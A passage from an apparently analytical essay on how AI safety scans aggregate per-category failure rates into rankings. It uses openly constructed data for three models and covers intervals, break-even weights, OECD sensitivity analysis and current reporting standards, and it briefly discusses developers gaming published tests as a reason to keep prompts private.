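For the six-probe scan, everything on the list would fit in about a page. The dates, version and checksum here are invented, like the results.

On 3 March the team chose the main score (the plain mean of the six failure rates) and five alternatives. On 10 March it ran version 2.1 of the scanner with its default configuration (checksum 4e7c). A separate file lists the categories of every test.

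| Constructed data: failures / tests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Persona jailbreak | 40 / 400 | 120 / 400 | 80 / 400 |
| P2 Encoding jailbreak | 20 / 200 | 60 / 200 | 40 / 200 |
| P3 Prompt injection | 40 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
| P4 Data leakage | 40 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
| P5 Toxic text | 20 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
| P6 Malware | 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
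| Main score | 23.3% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| 95% interval | 20.3% to 26.4% | 15.8% to 20.8% | 17.2% to 22.8% |
| Possible ranks, allowing for ties | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Ranks across all six rules | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

Model B has the lowest main score. Its lead over Model A is larger than chance would explain, but the scan can't distinguish Model C from either of them.

| Constructed data: rule | Safest first |
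|---|---|
| Every probe counts equally (main score) | B, C, A |
| Every prompt counts equally | A, C, B |
| Four equal categories: jailbreaks, injection, leakage, harmful content | B, C, A |
| Three equal categories: persona jailbreak, encoding jailbreak, other | A, C, B |
| Harmonic mean of the pass rates | B, C, A |
| Lowest pass rate | C, B, A |

No model is at least as safe as another on every probe. Model A is the safest on both jailbreak probes. Model B is the safest on prompt injection, leakage and toxic text, and all three models tie on malware. If the other four probes are weighted equally, B is best for a buyer who gives jailbreaks less than 43% of the total weight, and A is best for a buyer who gives them more than half.

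### Intervals and declared ties

The 95% intervals for Models A and B overlap slightly, between 20.3% and 20.8%, but the interval for their 5.0-point difference runs from 1.1 to 8.9, which excludes zero. C's score is 1.7 points above B's (−2.1 to 5.5) and 3.3 points below A's (−0.8 to 7.5), and both of these intervals include zero. C is therefore statistically tied with both models, although they aren't tied with each other, so a range of possible ranks describes the result better than first, second and third.

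*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on reporting norms by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, warns about overlapping intervals, using the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. The difference in that example is also well within the noise, but overlap is generally too strict a test, and a report that relied on it would wrongly treat A and B as tied.

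These figures treat the models' results as independent. If two models answered the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, an analyst who has each model's result on each prompt can calculate a narrower interval for the difference. A leaderboard with many models needs wider intervals to correct for the number of comparisons. If DiagSafe's eleven models were all equally safe, two or three of the 55 pairs would still look significantly different at the usual 5% level.

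### Break-even weights

A list of alternative rankings covers only the alternatives that somebody thought of. For weighted averages, a report can do better and state exactly where the order changes. Let $w_1$ to $w_6$ be the effective weights of the six probes, adding up to 1. Subtracting one model's score from another's gives, in percentage points,

$$S_A-S_C=-10(w_1+w_2)+20(w_3+w_4)$$

$$S_B-S_C=10(w_1+w_2)-10(w_3+w_4+w_5)$$

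$$S_A-S_B=-20(w_1+w_2)+30(w_3+w_4)+10w_5$$

A lower score is safer, so the break-even conditions are:

- A beats C when $w_1+w_2>2(w_3+w_4)$;
- B beats C when $w_3+w_4+w_5>w_1+w_2$;
- A beats B when $20(w_1+w_2)>30(w_3+w_4)+10w_5$.

The malware weight, $w_6$, is missing because all three models fail equally often in that category. Raising it shrinks the gaps between the models but can't change their order.

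Most readers would rather have one number to compare with their own situation. If the four probes other than jailbreaks share the remaining weight equally, the conditions reduce to the jailbreak share:

| Constructed data: jailbreak share of the weight | Safest first |
|---|---|
| Below 42.9% | B, C, A |
| 42.9% to 46.7% | C, B, A |
| 46.7% to 50% | C, A, B |
| Above 50% | A, C, B |

The main score gives jailbreaks 33% and the pooled average gives them 60%, so the two averages fall at opposite ends of the table.

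For a long leaderboard, a report could give each pair of neighbours a margin. Let $D$ be the gap between two models' overall scores, and let $d_i$ be the gap on probe $i$. Moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from one probe to another changes $D$ by $\delta$ times the difference between their gaps, so the smallest move that makes the models level is

$$\delta^*=\frac{|D|}{\max_i d_i-\min_i d_i}$$

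provided that the probe losing weight has that much to lose. On the main score, B and C become level if 8.3% of the total weight moves from toxic text to persona jailbreaks. The margin is 10% for A and B and 11.1% for A and C. All three are small, since each probe has 16.7% of the weight to begin with.

### How far ranks move under other choices

People who rank countries and universities have dealt with this problem for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to combining many measures into one index. It treats all weights, including equal weights, as value judgements, whatever method produced them.

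The handbook recommends two kinds of test. Uncertainty analysis varies the choices behind an index and records how far each country's rank moves. Sensitivity analysis then works out which choice caused most of the movement. The list of choices to vary carries over easily to model scans:

- leave out individual indicators (here, probes);
- allow for errors in the data, such as detector mistakes;
- fill in missing values in other ways;
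- put the indicators on a common scale in other ways;
- use other methods of setting weights;
- use other aggregation formulas;
- try other plausible values for the weights.

The first test is quick. In the constructed scan, dropping prompt injection leaves all three models with exactly 20% on the remaining five probes. Dropping leakage has the same effect, and dropping toxic text leaves B and C tied. Model B therefore leads on the main score only when all three of those probes are included.

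A small sensitivity analysis needs only four calculations. Those in the next table use different groupings and different formulas within each category, then average the categories with equal weight.

| Constructed data: A's failure score minus B's | Mean of the probes in each category | Worst probe in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Four categories | +11.3 points | +10.0 points |
| Three categories | −7.5 points | −6.7 points |

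Changing the grouping moves the gap between A and B by 17 to 19 points and reverses it, while changing the formula moves it by only about one point. A report comparing the two models should therefore explain the choice of grouping carefully, but can cover the formula in one line.

A rank range depends on which alternatives are listed. Model C's range is 1 to 2, but C came last in an earlier table that counted the probes with a pass rate of at least 85%. It would also come last under some weighted averages, such as one with half the weight on toxic text, 30% on jailbreaks, and 10% on injection and leakage together.

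Evaluators can try every possible set of weights instead of choosing a list. If all sets of six weights are equally likely, B is the safest model in 67% of them, A in 23% and C in 10%. C comes last in about 5%. These results still depend on the taxonomy. If a maintainer first splits the persona probe into four equal parts, the same method makes A the safest in 64% of cases, because jailbreaks now receive five of the nine weights.

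A better approach is to decide which weights are plausible for each broad subject and vary them within those limits. The OECD describes a method called budget allocation, in which each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators. It works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so it suits the top level of a safety taxonomy better than a list of 66 leaves. The spread of the experts' answers gives the range to test. If they all gave jailbreaks between 20% and 40% of the weight and split the rest equally, B would stay first across that range, and the report could say so.

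### Stated weights and real influence

A weight determines how much a category contributes to the score, but it doesn't determine how much that category separates the models. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured the second quantity for six published indices. Two of them, Saisana and Saltelli, had also worked on the OECD handbook. If $y$ is the overall score and $x_i$ is one component, they define the component's importance as

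$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[y\mid x_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

This is the share of the variation in overall scores that would disappear, on average, if every university or country had the same value of $x_i$. When the relationship is linear, it equals the squared correlation between $x_i$ and the overall score.

The paper's example is a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when rating staff. If the three ratings are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper gives 1/63 for each of these two, but the three shares have to add up to 1.) Giving all three ratings the same variance doesn't fully equalize their influence. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications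 are uncorrelated with both, teaching and administration each have a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications.

The published indices had similar gaps between weight and measured importance. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only about 9% of the total measured importance. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components a weight of 2/7 each. Holding one of them constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth, because some components were negatively correlated. In four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch, no set of positive weights could give every component its stated importance.

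By contrast, the four closely correlated components of the 2009 Human Development Index were about equally important, despite weights from 11% to 33%.

In safety leaderboards too, a category's weight can differ from its influence on the ranking. In the constructed scan, malware has a sixth of the weight but no influence on the order. A real category that almost every model passes likewise has little influence, while one with failure rates from 5% to 80% can decide the ranking even with a modest weight. A report should therefore show each category's correlation with the overall score beside its weight.

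The sign matters as well. On the main score, Model A is the safest against jailbreaks and the least safe overall, so failures on jailbreaks have a correlation of −0.98 with the total. The squared figure, 0.96, would make jailbreaks look like the basis of the ranking, when doing well on them goes with a worse rank. (Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the same thing could happen with thirty.)

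Low influence on the ranking does not by itself justify deleting a category. If all the models refuse to write malware, that result is still useful, and the next model might comply. The OECD handbook is similarly cautious about treating highly correlated indicators as redundant. In one index, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two may still deserve separate weights.

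### What existing standards ask for

Several groups proposed reporting norms for AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026. *EvalCards* (2025) makes an argument familiar from other sciences, that without reliable conventions "even important discoveries can distort rather than advance science". The proposals give stronger guidance on reporting models, judges and uncertainty than on reporting categories.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's recommendations come closest to the list at the start of this section. They ask for the full scoring configuration, including the aggregation rule. They also want developers to fix their protocols in advance, list every protocol they considered and test whether a claim survives reasonable alternatives. On categories, they ask developers to limit each claim to harms for which there is evidence that the measurement is valid, but they don't ask for a file that maps prompts to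 categories.

Li, Fung and colleagues propose a minimum standard of eight items for agent-safety benchmarks, including the threat model, the rate of refusing harmless tasks, 95% intervals, an audit of any judge model and severity-weighted harm scores. None of the eight concerns the taxonomy or how to combine categories, although severity weighting is itself a way of combining results, so readers would need to see the weights. The researchers call for shared risk categories in a separate recommendation.

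ISED's minimum list covers an evaluation's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. One item is the equation or code behind each measure, which could include an aggregation formula, but no item covers how tests are sorted into categories.

The government networks and agencies have concentrated on other kinds of test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure the parts of a concept separately, or at least avoid mixing them up, and judge all models by the same criteria. Both practices would help a safety comparison. However, the document mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

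In the United States, NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary, with one of its three parts covering analysis and reporting. A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty. Using one average to answer a question that calls for another confuses different notions of performance.

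NIST's most relevant work here may be its ARIA pilot, which combined different kinds of evidence about AI applications in "measurement trees". Like a taxonomy of probes, a measurement tree needs weights at each level. In the pilot's report, NIST lists three tasks for future work: weighting the indicators, carrying uncertainty through the tree and formalising its mathematics. For the leaderboard of AITE, a newer testing programme, NIST plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and measures of uncertainty.

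| Proposal | Categories | Combining results |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | In part: claims limited to harms with valid measurements | Yes, including alternatives |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | Only as a separate call for shared risk categories | Severity weights only |
| ISED | No | In part: equation or code for each measure |
| International Network | In part: components measured separately | Interpretation of results is out of scope |
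| NIST, ARIA pilot | Yes, as a measurement tree | Weighting is future work |

None of the first three calls for ranking the models again under a different grouping of the same tests. The OECD has recommended the equivalent for country indices since 2008.

Current practice falls some way short of even the narrower norms. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on simple pass or fail proportions, typically without intervals, and only 34% specified which risks they left out. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

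### Objections to fuller reporting

Buyers often need one number because they have to choose a model, and a page of rates for dozens of categories may not help them decide. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between people who want a single index, because it gets attention and supports decisions, and people who would report only the separate indicators, because they consider any weighting arbitrary. A report can satisfy both by leading with the main score and putting the rank range beside it, as in "18.3%, rank 1 to 2, or 1 to 3 under other rules". A buyer who knows which attacks to expect can also use the break-even share, which is a single number too.

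The effort required is a weaker objection, since regrouping stored responses takes only seconds of computing. Even DiagSafe's 11 models and 34 subcategories produce 374 rates, which fit in a small file. Checking labels and judges by hand is laborious, but that work is necessary for a ranking whether or not anyone publishes the details. Sensitivity analysis can save effort by showing which choices barely matter.

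Results for small categories are noisy, and leaving them out of a table doesn't remove that noise from an overall score that includes them. The remedy is to publish the counts with confidence intervals suited to small samples, such as the Wilson interval, and not to rank models within tiny categories. For a model with no failures in ten tests, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 28%. A team may merge small categories before calculating intervals, provided that it decides to do so before seeing the results and keeps the original counts in the data file.

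A more serious problem is that analysts can choose which alternative groupings to test. A developer could publish five that all favour its model and call the ranking robust. Fixing the list in advance helps, but someone who knows a model's weaknesses can still design a list that favours it, so the list should include groupings the developer didn't invent, such as the scanner's default and the OWASP list. Break-even weights are harder to manipulate because they cover every weighted average of the leaf scores. However, they don't cover minimums or cut-offs, and a developer could still hide a weakness inside a broad leaf. Outsiders therefore need the mapping file and the counts to test other options.

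Developers can also game published tests, and equal weights make small categories especially attractive targets. Suppose the developer of Model A trains it to refuse the 40 prompt-injection tests that it failed. Its main score falls by 6.7 points to 16.7%, moving it from last place to first. Fixing the 40 failures on persona jailbreaks would lower the score by only 1.7 points. In either case, the model might be no safer against new attacks.

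This is a reason to keep prompts private, but much less of a reason to withhold counts, formulas and category labels. ISED recommends withholding a large share of test data, along with any details that would help attackers, and describing the dataset instead. NIST's AITE programme also withholds its test data from developers before evaluation, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A mapping file can list each private prompt by a code, so that readers can regroup the results without seeing the prompts. If a scan uses both public and private prompts, the report should give both failure rates for every category, since a model that does much better on the public prompts has probably learned them.
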